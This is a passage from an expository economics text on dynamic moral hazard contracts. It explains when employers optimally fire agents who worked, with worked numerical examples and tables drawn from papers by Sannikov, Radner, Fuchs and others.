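where the present value is for an agent who starts at *W*<sub>pay</sub>. In the example *r*/(*γ* − *r*) is 2, so an extra dollar of liquidation value takes two such discounted dollars off the agent's maximum protection. If the investors can hire someone else, *L* is what they expect to make from the successor, less the cost of the change. An agent who is easy to replace therefore gets less room for bad luck than one who is hard to replace, even if the two are equally honest and equally good at the job.

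The credit line is also shorter when the agent has a better outside option, because he is more tempted to draw all of it and leave, and when he is more impatient, because deferred pay is then more expensive. The line is longer when the project is more profitable or riskier.

The agent's starting promised value depends on bargaining power. If investors compete to fund him, he gets the highest value at which they still recover their outlay. If many agents compete for the job, the owners choose the value that maximizes their own profit. That value is always below *W*<sub>pay</sub>, so he starts with part of the credit line drawn and is closer to termination.

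### Why an impatient agent always loses the job in the end

The agent in the running example could become safe from firing by reaching 70, but the agent in DeMarzo and Sannikov's model can't become safe, because the investors start paying him before he reaches that point.

Suppose the running example's agent still discounts by 0.95 but the principal now discounts by 0.98. If she delays a payment of 1 by one period, she owes him 1/0.95, which costs her 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, in today's money, so each period of delay raises the cost by about 3 percent. The last few units of promised value below 70 protect him only against very long runs of bad results, so they are worth almost nothing to her. She therefore stops raising his promised value before it reaches 70 and pays him in cash instead.

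Once the principal caps the agent's promised value, she will eventually fire him, because good results can't raise that value above the cap. With a cap of 20, for example, seven bad results in a row always end the job. If the agent works, the chance of such a run starting in any given period is one in ten million, but he faces that chance every period, and a less extreme mixture of results will usually get him fired sooner.

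The same reasoning applies to the firm. The agent's promised value moves up and down between *R* and *W*<sub>pay</sub>, always with the same amount of noise. However well he has done, the chance that it hits *R* within the next few periods never falls below some minimum. With the numbers in the 2004 example, a firm that starts with its credit line undrawn lasts about 15 periods on average, even though its agent never steals.

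Possamaï and Touzi study the reverse case, in which the principal is less patient than the agent. If the difference is small, not much changes. If it is large, no optimal contract exists, but she can get as close as she likes to the profit she would make if she could see the agent's effort, because pay in the distant future still matters to him and costs her almost nothing.

### Leaving because of success

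The terminations described so far all follow poor results, but in Spear and Wang's *When to Fire a CEO* (2005) they can also follow good ones. Earlier models permanently bound the firm and the executive to each other, while this one lets the firm return to the labor market for a new match. The firm fires an executive who has become "too poor to be punished effectively" after a run of bad results, and it forces out one who has become too expensive to motivate after a run of good results.

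The second exit arises when the agent cares less about an extra dollar as he gets richer, as most people do. The running example leaves this out. Its agent values every dollar equally, so a dollar motivates him as well at 70 as at 3.5. Suppose instead that the benefit of consuming *c* is √*c*, as in one of Sannikov's examples. Giving the agent a little extra benefit then costs about 2 per unit when he consumes 1, and 4 per unit when he consumes 4. Effort remains just as unpleasant, so compensating him for it costs more as his consumption rises, while the value of what it produces stays the same.

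Replacement also changes the firm's long-run behavior. Under a single permanent contract, an agent's promised value drifts until it reaches a level where it stays. In an earlier version of *When to Fire a CEO* (2002), Spear and Wang show that these one-way dynamics become stationary once firms can end contracts and start again, so one can study how often firms change their chief executives.

Sannikov's 2008 model has both exits, and he derives them from a single equation for the principal's profit. At the lower exit, the agent's promised value is zero. Because the agent can always choose not to work, any future pay would be worth something to him, so the principal can give him exactly zero only by never paying him again. The agent then stops working, and the principal's profit from then on is zero.

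When the agent's promised value reaches its upper threshold, the principal retires him on a fixed income. At that threshold, her profit from employing him has fallen to minus the cost of the pension, which is what she would get by retiring him. She retires him before the cost of compensating him for his effort exceeds what the effort produces, because she must also compensate him for the risk that incentives bring.

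When the promised value is near the firing threshold, Sannikov's agent gets no pay, a phase Sannikov calls probation. As in the running example, withholding pay makes the promised value rise away from the threshold as fast as possible. In simulations of Sannikov's numerical example, the agent is more likely to retire at the upper limit of the promised value than at the lower one, even though he starts near the lower one.

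The lower exit, dismissal, depends on there being a limit to how badly off the agent can be. Sannikov notes that without one, the principal could always punish him further and might never dismiss him. An outside option restores the limit, because the agent would quit rather than accept anything worse. The upper exit, retirement, is less certain. If the agent can grow into a bigger job, the principal may promote him instead of retiring him. Possamaï and Touzi show that this kind of retirement never occurs if the first bit of effort is no burden to the agent, or if it is a very heavy one. They also find that it never occurs when the principal can see effort, so retirement, like dismissal, results from the difficulty of motivating someone she can't watch.

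### When the job has an end date

An end date leaves the 3.5 threshold alone but makes safety cheaper. An agent with *n* periods to go needs only enough promised value to survive *n* bad results, which is

3.5 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95<sup>*n*−1</sup>) = 70 × (1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>).

With one period left, an agent needs a promised value of 3.5 to be safe from dismissal. With two he needs 6.825, the total rent from two separate one-period bonuses, and with ten he needs about 28. If the job has no end, a short run of bad results can get an agent with a promised value of 10 fired. The same agent is safe with three periods left, because three bad results can't exhaust his promised value before the work is over.

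*A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* works out what happens when the agent can vary his effort smoothly. He dislikes risk and receives a single payment at the end, which can't be negative. This limit also keeps his promised value from falling below zero at any earlier time. If that value reaches zero before the deadline, he stops working because he will get nothing whatever he does.

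The best contract asks for an amount of effort given by a strikingly simple formula:

effort = full effort × probability that his promised value lasts to the end.

If the principal could fine the agent, she would ask for full effort. Since she can't, she asks for 60 percent of full effort if he has a 60 percent chance of avoiding termination. She lowers effort toward zero as his promised value falls toward zero, because weaker incentives mean he loses less after bad luck and is more likely to survive it. In the running example she couldn't ask for partial effort, because the agent could only work or not work.

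For an agent with a given promised value, incentives therefore get stronger as the deadline approaches and there is less time for things to go wrong. This result doesn't depend on either of the reasons economists usually give for strong incentives late in a career, which are that executives near retirement no longer care about their reputation or are tempted to manipulate short-term results.

However high the agent's starting value, there is some chance that he will stop working before the contract ends, though this chance shrinks toward zero as the starting value rises. The principal therefore starts him above the lowest value that limited liability allows, even if he would accept that minimum. She would get no work from him at zero, and the first small amount of promised value benefits her greatly. This initial gift, the "Golden Hello", grows with the length of the contract, because a longer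 job leaves more time for a run of bad luck to exhaust it. Bargaining power alone wouldn't produce that pattern, since what an agent could get elsewhere doesn't depend on how long this job lasts.

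## Why the rule fires agents who worked and keeps some who shirked

The agent in DeMarzo and Sannikov's example never steals, and he still loses the firm after about 15 periods on average. A different contract might give him longer, but no contract that relies on the threat of firing can protect every agent who behaves well. The argument has three premises:

1. With enough bad luck, a worker can produce any record that a shirker can produce.
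2. The penalty for a bad record has an upper limit.
3. The agent works only because bad records make dismissal more likely.

For the threat of dismissal to make an agent work, some performance records must lead to dismissal, and shirking must make those records more likely. But an agent who works can also produce such a record, so the principal will sometimes fire an agent who worked.

Because penalties are limited, the principal can't make firing agents who worked extremely rare. Suppose the job is worth 10 to the agent, or 9.5 in today's money if he loses it next period, and he saves 1 by shirking today. Shirking must raise his chance of dismissal by at least 1/9.5, or 10.5 percentage points, to deter him. In the running example, a bad result is three times as likely from a shirker as from a worker, so if the principal fires only after bad results, a shirker's chance of dismissal is three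 times a worker's. The gap between them is then twice the worker's chance, so a worker must face at least a 5.3 percent chance of dismissal every period.

The argument doesn't apply to an agent whom pay alone motivates, such as one whose promised value has reached 70. It also doesn't apply to people who would work hard without being watched, but a principal who could count on agents doing so wouldn't need the threat of firing.

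### When the principal knows he worked

Under a contract that succeeds, nobody shirks, so every dismissal is a false dismissal, and the principal knows that when she carries it out.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) finds this surprising too. In the standard model, the principal sets pay much like a statistician inferring whether the agent shirked. She pays less after results that are more probable under shirking, and cuts pay more when the evidence is stronger. Yet she is sure of what the agent did before she sees any results, so there is "nothing to infer". She uses the likelihood ratio to decide in advance which records to punish, so that the punishment would fall mainly on a shirker if there were one.

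*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a similar pattern in a model of cartels. Several firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. They can't see each other's output, but they all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, they start a price war, competing for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. No firm ever cheats, and they all know that a low price came from weak demand, but they start the price war anyway. If they excused low prices, each firm would gain by overproducing, and once the price war has started, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

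The cartel has to punish every member because nobody can tell which firm to single out, whereas an employer can fire one person. In the model, recurring price wars hold a working cartel together, and Green and Porter warn outsiders against taking them, as economists had, as evidence that firms were trying to form a cartel and failing. Likewise, a steady trickle of dismissals for poor results is no evidence that the staff have been shirking.

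In *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Xiaojing Meng describes a model in which all candidates for chief executive are equally able, so the board gains nothing at the time from replacing one. The board can still benefit from committing to dismissals in advance, though for a different reason from the one here. The executive picks a project and privately learns how good it is. If the board kept executives who reported a poor project, it would have to offer them a bonus large enough to see it through, and an even larger bonus for a good project to keep anyone from reporting a good project as poor. If it dismisses those who report a poor project, with severance pay, it can offer the others less.

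The rule requires the principal to commit to the original contract and refuse to renegotiate it. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, points out that both sides could usually gain by rewriting the contract after the agent has acted but before the result is known. By then the risk the agent still bears no longer motivates him, and if he dislikes risk he would give something up to be rid of it.

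### Results that only a shirker could produce

Sometimes a bad result proves that the agent shirked. In one of Holmström's examples, output is the agent's effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the agreed effort is 5, an agent who delivers it produces between 5 and 6, so an output of 4.9 can only come from someone who shirked. The principal pays a fixed wage for 5 or more and imposes a heavy penalty for anything less. The agent works because doing so guarantees that he avoids the penalty.

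*Moral Hazard* gives another example, in which a Broadway producer puts on a show with other people's money. If he is honest, the show is equally likely to lose 100 or make 500. If he embezzles, he pockets 50, and the show is equally likely to lose 100 or make 100. The investors pay him 100 after a loss of 100 or a profit of 500, but at most 5.6 after a profit of 100, because only an embezzler could report one. An honest producer never gets the low pay. An embezzler goes undetected half the time, when the show loses money, but the threat of low pay is enough to keep the producer honest.

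Such contracts need some results that prove the agent shirked; it isn't enough that some prove the agent worked. Suppose a shirker always got a bad result, while a worker got one a tenth of the time. A good result would prove that the agent worked, but after a bad one the principal couldn't tell an unlucky worker from a shirker, so carrying out the threat would still mean firing some agents who worked. *Moral Hazard* calls the severe penalties inappropriate in cases like this, where shirking only narrows the range of possible results.

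An inspection might prove that an agent shirked when poor results can't. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, discusses an earlier model in which the principal has a monitor with some chance of detecting any shirking. He shows little interest in it because such a monitor is nearly as good as watching the agent directly, and he doubts that imperfect monitoring is usually that strong. Where such monitoring is available, it can replace firing. Grochulski and Zhang describe a model by Piskorski and Westerfield in which monitoring can catch a shirker, who then suffers a stigma that leaves him worse off than his ordinary outside option would. If monitoring is cheap, the stigma is severe enough and the principal has no attractive alternative, the best contract never ends in termination.

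### What a worker loses through bad luck

Most noisy results don't prove whether an agent worked or shirked. Careful lenders make some loans that default, and good salespeople have terrible quarters. For results like these, one can calculate the minimum loss that an agent who works must expect from being wrongly fired.

Let *c* be the cost of effort, and let a bad result have probability *p*<sub>work</sub> with effort and *p*<sub>shirk</sub> without. Suppose the principal pays a constant wage and fires the agent with a fixed probability *f* after each bad result. Losing the job costs him *D*, its value to him next period in today's money. By working he reduces his chance of dismissal this period by *f*(*p*<sub>shirk</sub> − *p*<sub>work</sub>), so he works only if

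*f*(*p*<sub>shirk</sub> − *p*<sub>work</sub>)*D* ≥ *c*.

An agent who works loses *f* *p*<sub>work</sub> *D* per period, on average, through false dismissal. Multiplying both sides of the condition by *p*<sub>work</sub>/(*p*<sub>shirk</sub> − *p*<sub>work</sub>) gives

average loss ≥ *c* *p*<sub>work</sub>/(*p*<sub>shirk</sub> − *p*<sub>work</sub>) = *c*/(*L* − 1),

where *L* is the likelihood ratio of a bad result.

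If the agent has more to lose, the principal can fire less often, but each dismissal hurts more. The two effects cancel, so the expected loss from firing does not depend on the value of the job.

Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, derives the same expression from different assumptions. In his model, only the employer sees how good the work is. If she could keep whatever the worker lost after a bad result, she would always report one, so a bad result has to destroy some value rather than transfer it all to her. Firing destroys value because both sides lose the relationship. Fuchs mentions that some baseball teams fine their players but give the money to charity, which serves the same purpose. He also proves that a constant wage, with no bonuses and no feedback until the worker loses his job, can match any other contract in this setting.

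In the running example *c* is 1 and *L* is 3, so the agent loses at least 0.5 per period to the risk of false dismissal. Suppose the wage is 2 and this loss is exactly 0.5. After subtracting it and the effort cost of 1, the agent gains 0.5 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the job is worth 10 to him, and losing it next period is a loss of 9.5 today. To make him work, a bad result must carry an expected loss of 5, so the principal has to fire him after one with probability 5/9.5 = 10/19, slightly more than half the time.

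| | Agent who works | Agent who shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Wage minus effort, per period | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of dismissal, per period | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Average time in the job | 19 periods | 6.3 periods |
| Chance of still having it after five periods | 76% | 42% |
| Value of the job to him | 10 | 10 |

Over five periods the principal fires 24 percent of agents who work and keeps 42 percent of agents who shirk. The contract still gives agents no reason to shirk. A shirker is twice as well off each period but tends to be fired sooner, so overall he does no better than a worker.

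A false dismissal harms the agent who worked, but if the principal can hire a replacement at no cost, nothing is wasted overall, because the newcomer gains the job that the old agent lost. The principal also loses, because she has to pay a wage above 1.5. A wage of 1.5 would only just cover the agent's effort and the risk of bad luck, so he would be no worse off if he were fired.

The cost rises steeply as results become less informative. If an agent who works still has a one-in-ten chance of a bad result, the least he can lose is as follows:

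| Chance of a bad result when shirking | Likelihood ratio | Worker's average loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.101 | 1.01 | 100 |

At a ratio of 2, the agent loses as much from false dismissals as from the effort. As the ratio approaches 1, that loss grows without limit. At 1.1, the wage would have to be above 11, which is more than even a good result is worth to the principal. She therefore does better to give up the threat of dismissal long before results become pure noise.

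Because the cost depends on the ratio, the worst result isn't always the best one to punish. Stole gives an example with three levels of output, in which high effort produces low, middling and high output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and low effort produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Low output is only 1.25 times as likely under low effort as under high effort, while middling output is four times as likely. If the principal fired agents for low output, an agent who works would lose at least 4 times the cost of effort per period. If she fired them for middling output, he would lose a third of the cost of effort. Firing agents for middling output but not for low output would look perverse to anyone who thinks dismissal is a response to harm.

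The same goes for the size of a disaster. Holmström considers a householder who can take precautions against a break-in but cannot affect how much the burglars take. The insurer should charge him the same deductible whatever the loss, because a break-in is some evidence of carelessness but the amount stolen adds none. A very expensive failure is a better reason to fire someone than a cheap one only if carelessness makes expensive failures more likely relative to cheap ones.

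### Very harsh penalties for very rare results

A principal could reduce the harm from false punishment by acting only on results with a very high likelihood ratio. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999), written in 1975, analyzes an extreme case. If the noise in output has a normal distribution (the bell curve), anyone can produce an extremely low result, but a shirker is overwhelmingly more likely to. The principal can set a standard so low that a worker almost never misses it, and make the punishment for missing it severe enough to deter shirking.

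Suppose that shirking lowers average output by one standard deviation and that effort still costs 1. The principal punishes any result below a cutoff, which the table gives in standard deviations below the average output of an agent who works. The last column shows the wage the principal would have to pay if losing the job were the only penalty.

| Cutoff | How often a worker misses it | Likelihood ratio | Penalty needed | Worker's average loss | Wage needed |
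|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 period in 44 | 7 | 7.4 | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 17 | 47 | 0.06 | 3.52 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 43 | 759 | 0.02 | 41 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 110 | 32,000 | 0.01 | 1,678 |

Each step makes false punishment rarer and lowers the worker's average loss from it. With no limit on penalties, the principal can bring that loss as close to zero as he likes, but never to zero. Stole gives a short proof for a worker who dislikes risk. It shows that the rarity of the punishment more than makes up for its harshness, so the outcome approaches the one the principal could get by watching the worker.

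The scheme fails because firing can take no more from the agent than the job is worth to him. A principal who wants a harsher penalty therefore has to make the job worth more. With the lowest cutoff, she would pay 1,678 a period for work that costs the agent 1. Holmstrom's 1979 paper restricts pay to a range because, in practice, the agent's wealth limits what he can lose.

In his lecture, Holmström agrees that the scheme is extremely unrealistic, partly because it assumes the agent chooses his effort once, without seeing how things are going. Real employees adjust their effort along the way. For example, a salesperson with a monthly target may hold back sales for next month once she has met it or can see that she won't. Under Mirrlees's lenient standard, an agent who saw early on that he was safely above the cutoff would have no reason to keep working. The principal also needs to know the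 exact shape of the distribution at results that may never have happened, which seems a lot to ask.

People do use a milder version. *Moral Hazard* cites Gary Becker's work on crime, in which a heavy penalty that courts seldom impose can deter as well as a light one they impose often, and costs less to enforce. A few unlucky offenders then suffer far more than their offense deserves. *Moral Hazard* also lists several conditions that favor such contracts. The principal must be able to punish severely, the agent must not be too averse to risk, shirking must make some otherwise improbable results likely, and people must believe that the principal will carry out the punishment. They are less likely to believe this as the penalty grows, particularly if everybody knows that the person about to suffer it did nothing wrong.

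### Trading one error for the other

The principal can fire the wrong agents or keep the wrong ones, and with the same results to go on, she can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. (Judging several results together changes the terms, as the next section explains.) In the running example she can choose how often a bad result leads to dismissal, provided that she pays enough to keep the threat effective:

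| Chance of dismissal after a bad result | Wage needed | Workers she fires within five periods | Shirkers she still employs after five periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.76 | 41% | 17% |
| 53% | 2.00 | 24% | 42% |
| 25% | 2.55 | 12% | 68% |
| 10% | 4.13 | 5% | 86% |

Under all four rules, the agent is just willing to work, and an agent who works loses an average of 0.5 per period from false dismissal. Under the strict rule the principal pays low wages but often replaces agents, while under the lenient rule she pays more than twice as much and rarely replaces anyone.

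The most lenient rule would be poor at identifying shirkers, but it still deters shirking. If the agent who earns 2 shirked for one period, he would keep his job 84 percent of the time. He would save 1 in effort, but his chance of being fired and losing 9.5 would rise from 5.3 to 15.8 percent, an expected loss of 1. The principal doesn't need to catch most shirkers as long as the added risk of being fired, multiplied by what the agent would lose, is at least as large as what he saves by shirking.

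For the same reason, better information can lead the principal to keep more shirkers. Suppose that shirking raised the chance of a bad result to 0.5 instead of 0.3, and that she adjusted the wage so that the job was still worth 10. She would then need to fire only 26 percent of the time after a bad result. Over five periods she would fire 12 percent of agents who worked instead of 24 percent, but she would keep 49 percent of any shirkers instead of 42 percent. Both groups would be fired less often because a bad result would be stronger evidence of shirking, so she could deter it with fewer dismissals.

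In practice a few agents will shirk under any contract, perhaps because they find effort harder than the principal realizes. Suppose one in ten does so under the contract with a wage of 2. After five periods, about 79 percent of the agents the principal has fired are ones who worked, because they outnumbered shirkers nine to one at the start. Among those still employed, the share of shirkers has fallen only from 10 percent to about 6. If she wanted to remove shirkers as well as give everyone a reason to work, she would have to choose her rule based on who is likely to remain, as an employer does when firing to remove the less able.

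## Judging results in batches

A principal who fires on single results makes many mistakes because each result is weak evidence. She can do much better by waiting and judging many results together. In the running example, an agent who works averages 1 bad result in ten periods and one who shirks averages 3. Over 50 periods the averages are 5 and 15. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of periods, but the random variation in each agent's count grows only with its square root. The standard deviation of the working agent's count rises from about 0.9 to 2.1.

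| Test | Workers she fires | Constant shirkers she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period, fire after a bad result | 10% | 70% |
| 10 periods, fire at 3 or more bad results | 7% | 38% |
| 10 periods, fire at 2 or more | 26% | 15% |
| 50 periods, fire at 10 or more | 2.5% | 4% |

With ten results she still has to decide which error she minds more. With 50 she can keep both below 5 percent.

### Radner's reviews

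Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, turned this idea into a complete arrangement between the two sides. The principal pays the agent a constant wage for a review phase of *R* periods, whatever the results. She then counts his successes. If *a* is the chance of success under the agreed effort, he passes when

successes ≥ *Ra* − *B*,

where *B* is a margin of error. The 50-period test above has this form, with 45 expected successes, a margin of 4 and therefore a quota of 41.

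An agent who passes starts a new review with a clean record. If he fails, the two sides spend *M* periods in a penalty phase, acting as they would in a one-period relationship, and then start again. Radner's agent is therefore punished temporarily instead of being fired, though the statistics of the test would be the same if he were fired.

The margin has to be wide enough to protect an agent who works and narrow enough that he can't exploit it. Radner makes it grow faster than the square root of *R* but more slowly than *R* itself. Suppose the margin is *R*<sup>0.6</sup>. In a review of 100 periods, it is about 16 results, or five standard deviations of a worker's count. In a review of 10,000 periods, it is about 251 results, or more than eight standard deviations. A worker is then even less likely to fail, yet the margin is only 2.5 percent of the results, down from 16 percent.

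If a very patient agent works throughout and fails each review with probability *φ*, his average benefit per period is close to

(*Rv*<sub>work</sub> + *φMv*<sub>penalty</sub>)/(*R* + *φM*),

where the two *v*'s are his benefits per period in the review and penalty phases. As *φ* shrinks, this approaches *v*<sub>work</sub>. Radner proves that if both sides are patient enough, such reviews can bring them as close as they like to the efficient outcome, with as small a chance of failure as they like.

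The result holds without a binding contract. The principal might be tempted to end a review period early once the agent has done so well that he could safely relax for the rest of it. The agent deters her by threatening to act only in his short-run interest for some time afterward.

### The agent who can see his score

The table compares error rates for agents who work in every period and agents who never work, but an agent who knows his own record has better options than always working or never working.

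In the ten-period test with dismissal at two bad results, 39 percent of agents who have worked so far have no bad results by the tenth period, so they will pass whatever they do. Another 23 percent have two or more and will fail whatever they do. Only the remaining two in five have a reason to work. The longer test has the same flaw. An agent with four bad results after 45 periods, which is about average for a worker, can stop working for the last five periods, because five more bad results would bring his total to only nine.

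Radner accepts that the agent will coast once he has met the quota and give up once it is out of reach. His theorem still holds because the principal can lose only a limited amount from coasting. An agent who works in good faith almost always passes, so his best strategy must leave him at least as well off. A strategy that often fails reviews can't do that, so he can save effort only within the margin the quota allows, which is a negligible share of the total in a long review. The result therefore gives little assurance to a principal whose reviews are short.

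Radner suggested that the principal could share the proceeds of any successes above the quota with the agent and make the penalty longer the further the agent falls short. He expected both changes to help but did not know whether they would make the scheme optimal.

Hiding the score stops the agent from timing his effort, but he can still shirk a little. In the 50-period test, an agent who shirks in ten periods keeps his job 85 percent of the time. Shirking once raises his chance of dismissal from 2.5 to 3.1 percent. To deter that single lapse, the job would have to be worth about 165 to him even if he didn't discount the future. In the running example, effort produces 9 per period on average and costs 1, so a job that lasted forever would be worth only 8/0.05 = 160 even if the agent received everything he produced.

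Discounting makes the incentive problem much worse, because an agent who shirks in the first period saves effort now and faces the penalty 50 periods later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the job would have to be worth more than 2,000 to deter this. The test is therefore no use for motivating this agent, even though it distinguishes workers from shirkers well.

The ten-period test is feasible if the agent can't see his results. His most tempting plan is then to shirk in all ten periods, and the job has to be worth about 23 to deter this, which takes a wage of about 2.59. An agent who works loses an average of 3.6 per review, in today's money, from the risk of false dismissal. He would lose 4.0 over the same ten periods if the principal judged each result separately. The ten-period test therefore reduces his loss by about a tenth, much less than one might expect from the improvement in the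 error rates.

### One punishment for many periods

A different batch rule saves more, even though it catches few shirkers. The principal looks at two results together and fires the agent only if both are bad. An agent who works in both periods faces a 1 percent chance of dismissal, and one who shirks once faces a 3 percent chance. Ignoring discounting, he must therefore lose 50 from dismissal to make shirking unattractive, and his average loss from bad luck is 1 percent of 50, or 0.5. This is the same loss as before, but it now covers two periods of effort.

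| Periods in the review | Worker's chance of dismissal | Chance if he shirks once | Penalty needed | Worker's average loss per review | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 500 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce introduced this idea in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991) and called it reusing punishments. In their model, two partners depend on each other's hidden effort, and both see signals of how well the partnership is doing. If they see the signals only at the end of a block of periods, the threat of a single breakdown can deter shirking in every period of the block.

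The saving arises because the agent bears the cost of a credible threat once per review instead of once per period. Punishing less often saves nothing in itself, because the penalty grows in exact proportion to its rarity. A longer review also gives no better evidence about a single lapse, since one period of shirking still triples the chance of dismissal. An agent who shirks in both periods of the two-period review keeps his job 91 percent of the time, but he loses 4 in expectation to save 2 in effort.

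The rule motivates the agent only if he doesn't learn his results until the review. One good result guarantees that he passes, so if he knew he had one, he would stop working until the next review.

### Why judging more often can make things worse

More frequent results can hurt the principal, even though she could ignore some of them, because the agent sees them too and adjusts his effort. How much they hurt her depends on whether the informative events are bad news or good news.

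Suppose an agent who works draws one complaint a month on average, and an agent who shirks draws three. In any short interval, a complaint is about three times as likely if the agent shirks. This likelihood ratio stays near 3 whether the principal judges the agent daily or hourly.

Now suppose the job brings sales instead, three a month if the agent works and one if the agent shirks. The principal can only punish an interval without a sale. A month without one is strong evidence of shirking, but an hour without one is normal even for an agent who works. The table applies the earlier formula for the least an agent who works can lose, assuming that effort costs 1 per month and that a month has 160 working hours.

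| How often she judges | Worker's loss per month, firing after complaints | Worker's loss per month, firing after no sale |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| Daily | 0.54 | 9.5 |
| Hourly | 0.50 | 80 |

If she judged him every minute, the threat based on sales would cost far more than any ordinary job could produce. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce likewise found that as the interval between their partners' decisions shrinks, bad news can still support some cooperation if it is informative enough, while good news can't support any.

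*Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) extends the result to a long-lived player, such as a firm, facing a series of customers who each deal with it once. It also considers results that sum so many small events that they move like a Brownian motion. If cheating makes these results more volatile, cooperation can be fully efficient for a patient firm, because a very large swing is then strong evidence of cheating. If honest conduct makes them more volatile, some cooperation survives. No cooperation survives if conduct changes only the average, because over a very short interval the noise is much larger than any change in the average, so a small drop is almost as likely from an honest firm as from a cheating one.

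That last finding does not apply to the contracts of Sannikov and of DeMarzo and Sannikov, which sustain effort under the same kind of noise. In those contracts, most of the value an agent loses after a bad result goes to the principal, who owes him less and can give it back after good results. In Fudenberg and Levine's model no such transfer is possible, so every punishment destroys value. When punishments come very often and rest on very weak evidence, they destroy all the value that cooperation could create.

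### When only the principal sees the results

Sometimes only the principal knows how well the agent did. An analyst's boss may be the only one who can tell whether a report was useful. A client may complain to the boss in confidence, or a buyer may be the only one who sees what condition a supplier's goods arrive in.

In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) studied long-term employment under these conditions, assuming that the principal tells the agent her evaluation after every period. The agent then keeps his job if his performance is above a cutoff and may lose it otherwise. Firing becomes the main incentive because, unlike withholding a bonus, it hurts the agent without enriching the principal.

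Fuchs dropped the assumption that the principal gives feedback in every period and let her wait. In his review contracts, she pays a fixed wage equal to the agent's average output, so she gains nothing by firing him or keeping him and has no reason to lie. At the end of each review, she fires him with a fixed probability if every result was bad. Otherwise, his record starts afresh.

The contract depends on the principal being indifferent between keeping the agent and firing him. If she had even a slight private reason to prefer one, she would no longer want to follow the rule.

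The agent's incentives are weakest in the first period of a review, when the penalty is furthest away. If the penalty is enough to make him work then, it is enough for the rest of the review, provided he gets no feedback in the meantime. In the version of Fuchs's model with a fixed end date and no discounting, any informative feedback makes the best contract unworkable.

Longer reviews waste less, but as Fuchs points out, they are also harder to implement. The principal can threaten the agent with no more than the loss of the relationship. Let *S*<sub>T</sub> be the value, after the cost of effort, that the relationship produces during a review of *T* periods. The share of the possible value lost to false dismissal is

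*c*/((*L* − 1)*S*<sub>T</sub>),

where *c* is the cost of effort and *L* the likelihood ratio of a single bad result. The numerator and *L* don't change with the length of the review, so the loss shrinks as *S*<sub>T</sub> grows.

The version of the running example in which a bad result costs the principal 25 shows how long a review can be. In this version, an agent who works produces 5.5 per period after the cost of his effort, and an agent who shirks isn't worth keeping. The principal can't replace the agent.

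| Discount factor | Longest review | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 periods | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 3 periods | 3.1% |
| 0.999 | 4 periods | 2.3% |

With feedback in every period, the loss would be 9.1 percent, however patient the two sides were. Waiting for a second result roughly halves it. Further reductions require much more patience, because each extra period makes an all-bad record ten times rarer. The job then has to be worth about ten times as much, which takes an agent who is about ten times as patient. Fuchs proves that the loss eventually vanishes as patience grows, but even a four-period review requires a great deal of patience.

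These contracts aren't the best possible ones, because the principal loses useful information whenever she erases the record. Fuchs could describe the best contract only in part. It depends on the whole history of results, and replacing a bad result with a good one never makes the agent more likely to lose his job. Under this contract, the principal also never keeps an agent she is certain to fire next period. That is a little surprising, since an agent who didn't know he would be fired might have done one more period of useful work.

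The full problem is hard because the agent also learns from the principal's silence. An agent who still has his job can infer that his record wasn't the worst possible, and he may even shirk to learn more about where he stands. The principal can no longer summarize the agent's position with one promised value that they both know.

Fuchs connects his results to the flat pay of most real jobs. He cites figures from Baker and colleagues (1994) that only 5 percent of workers report commissions or piece rates and 25 percent report bonuses based on subjective judgment. He also cites evidence that managers dislike rating their staff. Both findings fit the theory, but they have many other explanations.

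A second agent could remove the need to destroy value. The principal could promise a prize to whichever of two agents does better. She must pay one of them either way, so she gains nothing by lying about who won. In the running example, shirking lowers an agent's chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent, so the prize must be at least 10. She might also hire a supervisor on a fixed wage to do the rating. Fuchs warns that agents competing for a prize may collude or undermine each other's work, and that someone may bribe the supervisor.

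### How much waiting gains when both sides are patient

Radner and Fuchs both show that judging results in batches approaches efficiency as patience grows. Contracts based on promised value, which judge each result as it arrives, can approach efficiency too, so which method is better depends on which approaches it faster.

In *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) made that comparison for a wide class of repeated relationships. In one version, everyone sees each signal and incentives depend on the public record. In the other, only a principal or mediator sees the signals, and she can commit to any way of using them, including reviews of any length. The second version can never do worse, because she could act as if everyone had seen the signals.

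They found that hiding the signals can't do much better than making them public when the parties are very patient. If each party chooses from a finite list of actions, the waste under public signals shrinks in proportion to √(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the discount factor. Hiding the signals can improve on this by at most a factor that grows like √(−log(1 − *δ*)). For example, raising *δ* from 0.95 to 0.9995 makes the parties a hundred times more patient. The waste then falls about tenfold with public signals, and about sixteenfold at the best rate that hiding them allows. They also give an example in which a review scheme achieves that best rate.

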